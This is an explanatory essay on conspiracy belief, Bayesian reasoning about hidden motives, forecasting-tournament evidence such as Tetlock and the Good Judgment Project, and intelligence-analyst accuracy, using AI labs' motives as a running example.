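People jump to conclusions when they settle on an answer after seeing very little evidence. Psychologists first studied this in people with delusions. In *Thinking Preferences and Conspiracy Belief*, Pytlik, Soll and Mehl (2020) looked for it in 488 people without a known psychotic disorder, recruited online. In their task, a fisherman pulls fish from one of two ponds, one holding 60 orange fish and 40 blue, and the other the reverse. Participants saw up to ten fish, one at a time, and could name the pond whenever they felt ready. The researchers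 counted anyone who decided after one or two fish as jumping to conclusions.

The 69 people who did so had an average belief in 20 conspiracy theories of 2.99 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.58 for everyone else, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = .53). If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen jumper would score higher than a randomly chosen non-jumper about 65 per cent of the time. Across the sample, the correlation between the number of fish seen and conspiracy belief was only r = −.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. Trust in one's own intuition was a better predictor, at r = .36.

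The cautious participants did not have much better evidence. The first two fish were orange, which made the orange pond 69 per cent probable. The cautious participants stopped after about five fish on average, when the probability was 77 per cent. Whether the extra three fish were worth waiting for depends on how harmful a delay or a mistake would be. Bortolotti (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, argues that hasty and suspicious reasoning is common among healthy people, and that it can be useful when a threat is close or people are competing for scarce resources.

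Imhoff and Bertlich raise a more serious problem. Most studies measure conspiracy belief by asking about theories that are almost certainly false, so they may be measuring a willingness to agree with implausible claims of any kind. Imhoff and colleagues made up conspiracy theories and had people rate how plausible they were. One theory that people found plausible was that a shadowy organisation used AI to manipulate elections, and one they found implausible was that a government staged a terrorist attack on a train station. People who did badly on a test of analytic thinking were more likely to believe the implausible theories, but no more likely to believe the plausible ones.

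In a second study, the researchers varied whether the evidence supported a conspiracy or another explanation. Weak reasoning was again associated with belief in the conspiracy only when the evidence made it implausible. Many theories about AI labs' motives are plausible, so believing one is little evidence of how well a person reasons.

### Distrust of institutions

Distrust of political institutions predicts conspiracy belief better than intentionality bias or jumping to conclusions does. *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas During the Pandemic* measured conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to think that secret plots govern events. Its correlation with trust in political institutions was −.57 in Belgium and −.58 in France, so this trust accounts for about a third of the variation in conspiracy mentality. The correlations were −.43 and −.39 for trust in scientific and medical institutions,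 and close to zero for trust in medical staff.

The link between conspiracy belief and political distrust was weaker in *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, a study of three countries. Conspiracy belief correlated at −.34 with political trust, while paranoia correlated at only −.04. Some of the link may come from the survey questions. One statement researchers use to measure conspiracy mentality is that politicians are the string puppets of hidden powers, and anyone who agrees has already expressed distrust.

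Distrust could cause conspiracy belief, or the reverse. *Validity testing of the conspiratorial thinking and anti-expert sentiment scales* cites evidence that hearing a conspiracy claim lowers people's trust in government institutions, including ones the claim doesn't involve. Institutions can also give people good reason to distrust them. Imhoff and Bertlich note that conspiracy mentality is more common in more corrupt countries, where suspicion is more often correct.

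Distrust can give someone a reason to doubt a stated motive, but it doesn't identify the hidden one. Cassam describes a study in which people who believed that Princess Diana had faked her death were also more likely to believe that she was murdered. The two claims can't both be true. These people seem to have been confident only that the official account was false. Someone who distrusts a lab may similarly accept one hidden motive after another.

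### Are conspiracy theories suspect as a class?

Philosophers disagree about whether being a conspiracy theory counts against a theory. Generalists think conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. Particularists, including M R. X. Dentith and Lee Basham, think people should judge each theory on its own evidence.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation of an event that includes a conspiracy as an important cause. Charles Pigden points out that, on such a definition, everyone who knows some history is a conspiracy theorist. Cassam uses the term only for theories that are speculative, contrary to received opinion, extravagantly complicated, amateurish and immune to counterevidence. By this definition, the theory that Guy Fawkes plotted to blow up Parliament is not a conspiracy theory. Particularists could agree that a theory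 with all five features is unlikely to be true, and still say that nobody can tell whether a new theory has them without examining it.

Cassam accepts that people can be suspicious of conspiracy theories as a class and still examine each one. Bayes' rule allows both, because suspicion of the class is a low prior, and evidence about a particular theory enters through the likelihoods. It is harder to decide which class a new theory belongs to. The claim that a lab exaggerates its safety worries to impress investors belongs with claims of ordinary corporate spin, while the claim that all the labs invented those worries together belongs to a class with a much worse record.

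Cassam's strongest point is about how people get their evidence. The reporters who uncovered Watergate had an inside source, whereas the philosopher Richard Popkin, who wrote a book proposing a conspiracy behind President Kennedy's assassination, had no such access and no forensic training. Access to documents is a better guide to reliability than credentials, though, since the burglars who exposed COINTELPRO weren't professional investigators but had the FBI's own files.

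Cassam also argues that many conspiracy theories are political propaganda. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery from 1903, was meant to incite hatred of Jews, and anyone who weighs it as a serious explanation misses that purpose. Rivals and foreign governments may also have reasons to spread stories about a lab's motives. Such stories can still be true, so their usefulness to a rival is only a reason to ask for better evidence.

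Keeley argued that we should become more suspicious of a conspiracy theory as it ages. If many people have investigated it and found nothing, its supporters must suppose that the press and the investigators are also part of the plot, and eventually that almost nobody can be trusted. Basham replied that powerful institutions are hierarchical and experienced at controlling information, and that news organisations may find some stories too "toxic" to report. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, agrees with Basham that conspiracy theories should not be dismissed easily, but calls Basham's considerations far from decisive. The press did publish the story of the NSA's requests within months, but we don't know how many stories it has suppressed.

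### How long can a conspiracy stay secret?

People often dismiss conspiracy theories by saying that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon. If N people keep a secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any year, then the probability L that it has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

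Here φ is the probability that at least one person gives the secret away in a given year. Grimes assumed that the conspirators try to keep the secret, that a single leak exposes it, and that outsiders never discover it. He also assumed that leaks are independent, so one person's leak does not make another's more likely.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out:

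| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He then used the lowest p, which favours the conspirators. A conspiracy to fake the moon landings involving 411,000 people, the peak number of NASA employees, would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members to keep its chance of exposure below 5 per cent for ten years.

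Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip, posted *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointing out that the formula fails when the number of conspirators changes. In the original version, the probability that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with an integral over time. The results for a constant number of people stand, including the figures above. The correction leaves another oddity in place. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so under the formula even a conspiracy of the entire human race would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first year.

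Hagen objects mainly to the data. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many didn't. Grimes acknowledges that this may make p too high, but thinks his other cautious choices more than make up for it. Hagen also objects that the three cases are very different. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, while the contractor Edward Snowden had to take enormous personal risks to reveal PRISM.

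The number of people who know the secret matters even more. Grimes counted everyone at NASA, although Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been enough to fake the moon landings. Grimes also counted 714,000 employees of eight drug companies as party to a suppressed cancer cure, although employees of seven of the companies wouldn't know about a cure that managers hid at the eighth. Grimes replies that other scientists would notice fraudulent data, so nearly all of them would have to join in. This is reasonable for climate science, but much less so for a discovery that one company never publishes.

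Recalculating with different counts changes the result substantially. If 411 people had faked the landings, the chance of exposure within 50 years would be only 8 per cent using Grimes's p. But he got that p by counting every NSA employee as knowing about PRISM. If only 300 of them knew, p would be 100 times higher, and the same 411 people would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within about 19 years.

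The model is even less useful for inferring hidden motives. Thousands of employees may help to postpone a launch, but only a few executives need to know the real reason. If ten people know, even Grimes's highest value of p gives only a 2.4 per cent chance of a leak in ten years. The absence of a leak is therefore strong evidence against a motive only if many people would have to know about it, and weak evidence otherwise.

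A conspiracy can also succeed even if it is later exposed. The philosopher David Coady points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. Leaks don't always expose a conspiracy, either. Hagen mentions Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the assassination of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury accepted his account, but the government rejected it.

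### Why proven conspiracies don't give a base rate

Watergate, COINTELPRO, Tuskegee, PRISM and the Iran-Contra affair show that governments sometimes conspire. To estimate from such cases how often a new theory will be true, one would also need to count the false theories. Ten proven cases would be 50% of the total if people had proposed twenty theories, but only 0.5% if they had proposed two thousand.

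Some proven conspiracies don't count as successes for conspiracy theorists. Imhoff and Bertlich doubt that anyone had a conspiracy theory about PRISM before Snowden exposed it. COINTELPRO is a better example of a success, because activists had suspected infiltration before the program was exposed. To measure how well people infer hidden motives, a researcher would need a list of theories written down before the evidence came out, including those that were never confirmed.

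Proven cases are also likely to be more scandalous than the rest, so they are a poor guide to something as ordinary as a postponed product. They still show what kinds of things institutions have hidden, and they make it unreasonable to give a secret government programme a prior of zero.

### Theories that absorb contrary evidence

Cassam's last feature, immunity to counterevidence, harms a theory's reliability most. Supporters can treat missing evidence as proof of a successful cover-up and contrary evidence as a false trail, so every outcome seems to fit the theory.

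Probabilities don't allow this. Suppose someone thinks that a lab's safety talk is only marketing. If the lab delays its next model, they call the delay a publicity stunt, and if it releases the model on time, they say that it never cared about safety. They can't give both outcomes a likelihood of 0.9, because the likelihoods of a delay and of no delay have to add up to 1. More generally, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

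P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability a person assigns to a hidden motive should equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after a delay and after an on-time release, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a delay would raise the probability, an on-time release must lower it. If neither outcome would lower it, neither can raise it, and the person can learn nothing about the motive from whether the lab releases on time.

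The postponed launch shows what a cover-up costs a theory. The secret government request had a probability of 0.15. Suppose a reporter with good sources investigates, and would find signs of a request 60 per cent of the time if there had been one, and 2 per cent of the time if there hadn't. The reporter finds nothing. The probability of a request falls to

(0.15 × 0.4) / (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.98) = 0.07

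Someone attached to the theory may now say that there was a request and that officials hid it too well for the reporter to find. This version predicts the failed search perfectly, but it covers only the 40 per cent of requests that the reporter would have missed. Its prior was therefore 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.06, and its posterior is the same 0.07. Giving the new version the old version's prior of 0.15 would wrongly leave the probability at 0.15 after the failed search. If two more independent reporters with equally good sources also found nothing, the correct probability would be about 0.01, but someone who repeated the mistake would still put it at 0.15 or slightly above.

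Some searches have little chance of succeeding, so it isn't always wrong to discount their failure. Keeley concedes that people may actively obstruct an investigation into what they did. Discounting the failure is reasonable if someone judged beforehand that the search was unlikely to succeed, but not if they decided so only after it failed.

Hattersley, Brown and colleagues propose in *Of tinfoil hats and thinking caps* (2022) that conspiracy theories "overfit", meaning that they match the facts they were built around at the expense of applying more widely. A commentator who revises a theory about a lab after every announcement can end up with one that accounts for everything the lab has done but doesn't help predict what it will do next.

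A trusting reader can make the same mistake by taking every delay as proof that a lab is cautious and every release as proof that its safeguards are ready.

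## Which reasoning habits improved accuracy in forecasting tournaments

Someone who explains an event afterwards can keep adjusting a theory until it fits. In a forecasting tournament, people state their probabilities in advance, and the organisers score them, often with the Brier score, once the outcome is known. Many questions are about what governments will do, so the results are more relevant to how institutions behave than experiments with urns are. Some forecasters also write down their reasons, so researchers can check which kinds of reasoning are associated with accuracy.

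### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from people who made predictions as part of their work. As Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe it, some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether there would be open war in Korea. (WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a total of more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, probably because it counts the probability of each possible answer separately.)

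The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that those who were 90 per cent confident were right about 70 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that gives a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering "50 per cent".

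Tetlock found that experts' accuracy depended on how they thought. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, he divided them into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things, and the foxes forecast more accurately. Hedgehogs applied one analytical tool to many subjects, ignored what they saw as distractions, often called things certain or impossible, and said "moreover" more often than "however". Foxes drew on many tools and sources and were much less sure of themselves. A hedgehog's forecast is much like an inference to the loveliest explanation, because one idea accounts for many events.

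Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores from Tetlock's book, on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Two rules that repeated the frequencies of the recent past | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Two rules that extended the trend in each case | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.07 |

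Hedgehogs, who fitted events to one big theory, did worse than chance. But the gap between foxes and hedgehogs (0.04) was smaller than the gap between foxes and the best models (0.055). The best foxes could explain about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7 per cent, while the best models averaged 47 per cent.

Education, experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and better-known experts did slightly worse. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than in fields they knew less about. Tetlock said in the interview with WNYC Studios that this is because people can use their knowledge selectively to justify extreme predictions. A commentator who knows a lot about AI labs and believes everything they do is about money may likewise have plenty of facts to support each new claim.

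Foxes also changed their minds more than hedgehogs when events surprised them. Tetlock compared how far experts moved with how far Bayes' rule required them to move, given the odds they had stated earlier. Collins reports that in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59 per cent of the required amount and hedgehogs 19 per cent. Suppose a commentator is 80 per cent sure that a lab's safety talk is marketing, and then sees evidence that should lower this to 50 per cent. A typical fox would end up at about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog at about 74. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident when they should have become less confident.

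Too much open-mindedness can also reduce accuracy. Tetlock asked some experts to consider several alternative scenarios before making their forecasts. Hedgehogs rejected the scenarios that didn't suit them, and their scores stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and did worse, because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. Someone who lists exotic motives for a lab's silence may also give them too much weight.

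### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock had only observed how his experts thought, so he couldn't tell whether their style of thinking made them accurate. In a later tournament, he could run experiments. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university-based teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers worked on one of these teams, the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions.

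Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree. IARPA asked them 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and they could change their forecasts until a question closed. In the first year, some received no training, and others took one of two courses lasting about 45 minutes:

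- Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change.
- Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average the estimates of models, polls and experts, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates.

Some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and some discussed the questions in online teams. These are the average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period a question was open. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

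| Condition | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.39 | – | 0.36 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.32 | – | 0.28 |

Working in teams improved accuracy more than training did, apparently because members shared news, questioned one another's reasons and encouraged one another. In the second year, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else. Most readers who try to work out a lab's motives from the news are also untrained and work alone.

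After the first year, the project put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams of 12. In the second year they scored 0.19 in the same middle period. Their scores didn't move back towards the average, as they should have if the forecasters had just been lucky. Their advantage came from some mixture of talent and working with other top forecasters, and the two effects can't be separated with this design.

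*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the effect of the training in all four years. Among people working alone, the training improved Brier scores by 10 or 11 per cent in the first year, depending on the course, and by 12, 6 and 7 per cent in the next three. In the first year, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.38. On yes-or-no questions, that is like raising the probability given to the right answer from 54 to 56 per cent. The gain is small, but the training took less than an hour.

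Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training helped less than probability training, while Chang and colleagues found no difference between the two. Chang's team analyzed only forecasters who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, which may explain the discrepancy.

The project also retested the fox and hedgehog idea, less thoroughly. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, had 743 forecasters rate how much they resembled a fox or a hedgehog, and the ratings did not predict accuracy. A single self-rating may be too crude a measure, since few people know how they think. Accuracy correlated with working in a team (.30), probability training (.17) and scores on a test of open-minded thinking (.10), as well as with intelligence and political knowledge.

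Forecasters' early accuracy helped predict their later accuracy. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, by which point people had answered about 15 on average. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. If commentators on AI labs each made 15 clear predictions, readers could start to tell which ones deserved attention.

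### Reading a leader's mind or counting his launches

In 2019, forecasters in another IARPA tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues contrast two forecasters' reasons. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. The other wrote that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

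The person who tried to read Kim's mind took the inside view, judging the case from its own details, while the other took the outside view, judging it from how often similar events had happened before. Kim's wish for attention is a hidden motive that would explain a launch very well. But Kim might have felt ignored for years without launching anything, so the motive alone is a poor guide to the probability of a launch within a given 15 weeks. A count of past launches can at least provide a starting figure.

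North Korea fired only short-range missiles in that period. It tested a medium-range one on 2 October, two days after the deadline. The forecaster who inferred Kim's motives may well have been right about them and still lost points, because the question was about dates.

Chang and colleagues have broader evidence. By the third year, the project's training included ten principles. One was to use comparison classes (sets of similar past cases). Another was to know "the power players and their preferences", which is close to reasoning from motives. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used each time they explained a forecast. The researchers then averaged the Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions:

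| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |

Forecasters appealed to powerful people's preferences over two and a half times as often as to comparison classes, but their forecasts were no more accurate when they appealed to preferences than when they ticked nothing. When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better accuracy. The forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so perhaps good forecasters favoured comparison classes. The data suggest that thinking about preferences added little for people who were trying hard to be right, though they don't show that it makes forecasts worse.

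### What good forecasters write

People often misremember how they reached a judgement, so Karvetski and colleagues looked at what forecasters had actually written. They used software to measure two things in each rationale, the written explanation that comes with a forecast:

- **Use of comparison classes.** The researchers trained a program on 100 pairs of rationales, one in each pair using a comparison class and the other not. It learned to look for words such as "year", "last" and "average", and gave each rationale a score from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated at .52 with human ratings.
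- **Dialectical complexity.** An existing program scored from 1 to 7 how far the writer weighed conflicting considerations against each other. The researchers expected this to help more than elaborative complexity, which means piling up reasons for the same conclusion.

The first study covered 485 people whom IARPA had recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They wrote 27,507 rationales in the 2019 tournament, averaging 73 words each. Because some questions were harder than others, the researchers compared each forecast with a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day.

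Accuracy correlated at .20 with dialectical complexity (giving reasons on different sides of a question) and at .18 with the use of comparison classes. It correlated at only .11 with elaborative complexity (giving more reasons for the same view), about the same as with word count (.12).

The second study returned to the Good Judgment Project and covered 69,263 forecasts and 1,948 forecaster-years, counting each person once for every year they took part. Accuracy correlated with the use of comparison classes (.32) and with dialectical complexity (.28). In the fourth year, the software's score predicted accuracy better (.33) than forecasters' own ticks in the comparison-class box (.15).

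These effects are modest. If the scores are roughly normal, the forecaster who used comparison classes more would be the more accurate of two about 56 per cent of the time in the first study and 60 per cent in the second. Length accounts for some of the effects, since longer rationales have more room for both habits. In the first study, word count correlated at more than .70 with both comparison-class use and dialectical complexity. If both correlations were .75, controlling for length would leave correlations with accuracy of about .14 for comparison classes and .17 for dialectical complexity.

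These figures come from the manuscript. The abstract of the published version, *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022), reports the same two main findings but omits a third, that top forecasters focus more on the past. That finding had held up less well than the other two. In the first study its correlation was only .13, which chance could explain after accounting for word count.

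Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) had found similar patterns in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, which compared the 500 best and 500 worst of 2,284 forecasters on a public website. The best wrote more uncertain statements, quoted outside sources more often and paid more attention to the past. "However" and "based on the" were typical of the best forecasters, and "he will" and "he's a" of the worst. The phrases typical of the worst fit the idea that poor forecasters focus on personalities, though they are weak evidence for it. Using only the words, a program could identify a forecaster's group about 70 per cent of the time.

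### Does the writing cause the accuracy?

Most of this evidence is correlational. Intelligent people might both forecast well and write in a balanced way, without the writing helping. The experimental conditions in the Good Judgment Project give a partial test, because they changed both what people wrote and how accurate they were:

| Condition | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) | Extra words per rationale |
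|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.09 | 16 |
| Working in a team | 0.18 | 9 |
| Being a superforecaster | 0.23 | 26 |
| Process accountability | 0.04 | 21 |

Under process accountability, the organisers judged people on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, instead of only on accuracy. Allowing for the length of the rationales, all four conditions raised the comparison-class score by the same small amount (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). If mentioning comparison classes were the main cause of the gains in accuracy, those gains should have been similar across the four conditions, but the largest was nearly six times the smallest.

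Forecasters who knew someone would grade their reasoning wrote much more but forecast only slightly better. A commentator could likewise add a base rate and a few uses of "however" to a theory about a lab without making it any more likely to be true. Language models can now write in this style on any subject, so the style is probably a weaker sign of skill than it was when these forecasters wrote their rationales.

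Good forecasters do sometimes consider motives. Karvetski and colleagues give two longer rationales for the North Korean question. In one, the forecaster says that North Korea has no fear of testing missiles and will probably do so again, if only to annoy its opponents. This rationale scored 1.5 out of 7 for integrative complexity, a broader measure that includes dialectical complexity. In the contrasting rationale, the forecaster also guesses at motives, saying that the country may feel forgotten and want to raise its profile. But they describe a recurring pattern of sanctions, provocation and aid, mention the 2017 tests, and consider that too much attention could cause trouble with China. They conclude that a launch is possible but not very likely, treating the motive as one consideration among several.

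### Choosing a comparison class

The outside view needs a sensible comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues concede that shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a comparison class that groups dissimilar cases. In Tetlock's study, the two rules that only repeated recent frequencies did worse than random guessing.

A crude reference class can still be a useful check. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it turned out to have none. Chang and colleagues calculated that about 13 per cent of countries had such weapons at the time (26 of 194), or 17 per cent in the Middle East (3 of 18). These figures leave out Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, so 17 per cent was surely too low a starting point. But people should still have asked whether the new evidence was strong enough to justify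 going from 17 per cent to near-certainty.

Outsiders can use comparison classes to forecast what labs will do without knowing anyone's motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs have postponed 20 model launches, and 12 of the models came out within a month. The starting forecast that a newly postponed model will come out within a month is then 60 per cent. Suppose also that the lab gives no reason for the delay, and that labs gave none for 7 of the 20 earlier delays. If 3 of those 7 models came out within a month, the forecast falls to 43 per cent.

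The narrower class is more relevant but has only 7 cases. If one of them had gone the other way, the forecast would have been 29 or 57 per cent. Someone who forecasts by first guessing the motive has equally few cases and also has to guess how each motive would affect the launch date. In the illustrative example of the postponed launch, weighting all the motives gave about 45 per cent, so the extra work may not change the forecast much.

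### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have had a mixed record on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

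The superforecasters and the experts both expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did far better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute also reported that the superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard that year, so those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better.

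One bad miss doesn't prove that anyone was badly calibrated, since things with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen. But nearly all the misses were in the same direction. Past cases are a good guide only while the world keeps behaving as it did, and AI progress sped up. Inferring what a lab is hiding from how labs used to behave carries the same risk.

These questions were mostly about what AI systems would be able to do. Decisions by labs and governments may be harder to forecast, because a few executives can settle a launch date in private, while a test score depends on the work of thousands of engineers. But they may also be easier, because they often follow published timetables, such as those for parliamentary votes or product events. Accurate forecasts of AI benchmark scores would therefore be weak evidence that someone can predict the NSA's next secret request.

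AI systems now forecast too. ForecastBench, a test run by the institute, compares them with people on questions from datasets and prediction markets. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged that the best systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the models are competing with an old score. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.)

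Other comparisons are older or less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, ordinary commercial models on the forecasting site Metaculus were close in accuracy to the combined forecast of the site's users but still well behind its professionals. That comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting.

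On its market questions, ForecastBench gives the AI systems the current market price, which is already a fair estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters on the site did worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number tested. Whatever their reasons for departing from the price, those 442 would have been more accurate overall if they had copied it. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came closest to beating the price.

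### From events to motives

Forecasting tournaments score predictions about events, such as whether a missile was launched. IARPA never checked judgments about motives, such as whether Kim felt ignored. So the evidence that using comparison classes and balanced reasoning improves forecasts doesn't show that these habits help people identify motives, though it would be surprising if overconfidence and neglect of base rates did less harm when people infer motives.

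Tournament questions must also have public answers, usually within months. That excludes cases where an institution keeps its secret, which is when people rely most on explanatory fit.

Motive claims can still face the same kind of test if people say in advance what they expect to see. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought agree on bets that would separate them, and keep scorecards that encourage the losers to admit it. Suppose that one commentator thinks the labs called for a slowdown in September 2026 to save money, and another thinks they were frightened. Each gives probabilities for the next six months (the numbers and outcomes are invented):

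| Event | If the motive is money | If the motive is fear | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs cut spending on training | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| They keep to the slower pace after a rival breaks it | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| They let outside inspectors check | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |

If the events are otherwise independent, the probability of these outcomes is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.45 if the motive is money, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 if it is fear. Someone who started with even odds should now be about 82 per cent sure that money was the motive.

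But that assumes only two possible motives. A third commentator might say that the labs had run short of computing power, and give the same probabilities as the one who blamed money. If all three theories were equally likely at first, money and the shortage would each end up at about 45 per cent and fear at 10 per cent. Scoring the forecasts on these three events would make fear less likely, but it could not separate the other two theories. To do that, the commentators would have to find an event for which the two theories imply different forecasts, such as whether the labs would resume training as soon as new data centres opened.

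## How well intelligence analysts have judged governments' intentions

Intelligence analysts often have intercepted messages, satellite photographs and spies' reports, none of which is available to somebody wondering about an AI lab. Yet few agencies could say how often their analysts are right. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) points out that most don't track how their forecasts turn out. That leaves analysts little chance to learn from their mistakes. Mellers and colleagues mention an experiment in which the wording of a risky choice swayed intelligence analysts more than college students, and suggest that the analysts may have picked up bad habits on the job.

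### The Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability in internal drafts, and outside experts looked up what happened. If a probability above 50 per cent counts as a "yes", the analysts were right 94 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.074, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Always giving the overall frequency of such events as the probability would have scored 0.24.

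The analysts' forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, against about 20 per cent for the best of Tetlock's political experts. The comparison favours the analysts a little, because Tetlock chose his experts' questions, while the analysts mostly chose what to forecast. Managers and colleagues also reviewed each forecast, so the accuracy reflects a team's work.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The best simple correction Mandel and Barnes found raised forecasts of 75 per cent to 90 per cent and forecasts of 90 per cent to certainty. The analysts were most underconfident about the forecasts that were hardest or mattered most to policy, perhaps because they knew that sceptical officials would hold them to account.

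Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. They could translate 2,013 of these into probabilities, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. The other 1,609, or 44 per cent, were worded too imprecisely to score. The analysts still did much better than various kinds of guesswork when all of those were given a probability of 50 per cent.

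Neither study reports what share of the forecasts concerned intentions. In the first, the researchers recorded each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, and the analyst's experience, but not whether the forecast was about a government's aims. One forecast they print gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. An analyst could get that right just by knowing that countries seldom start wars.

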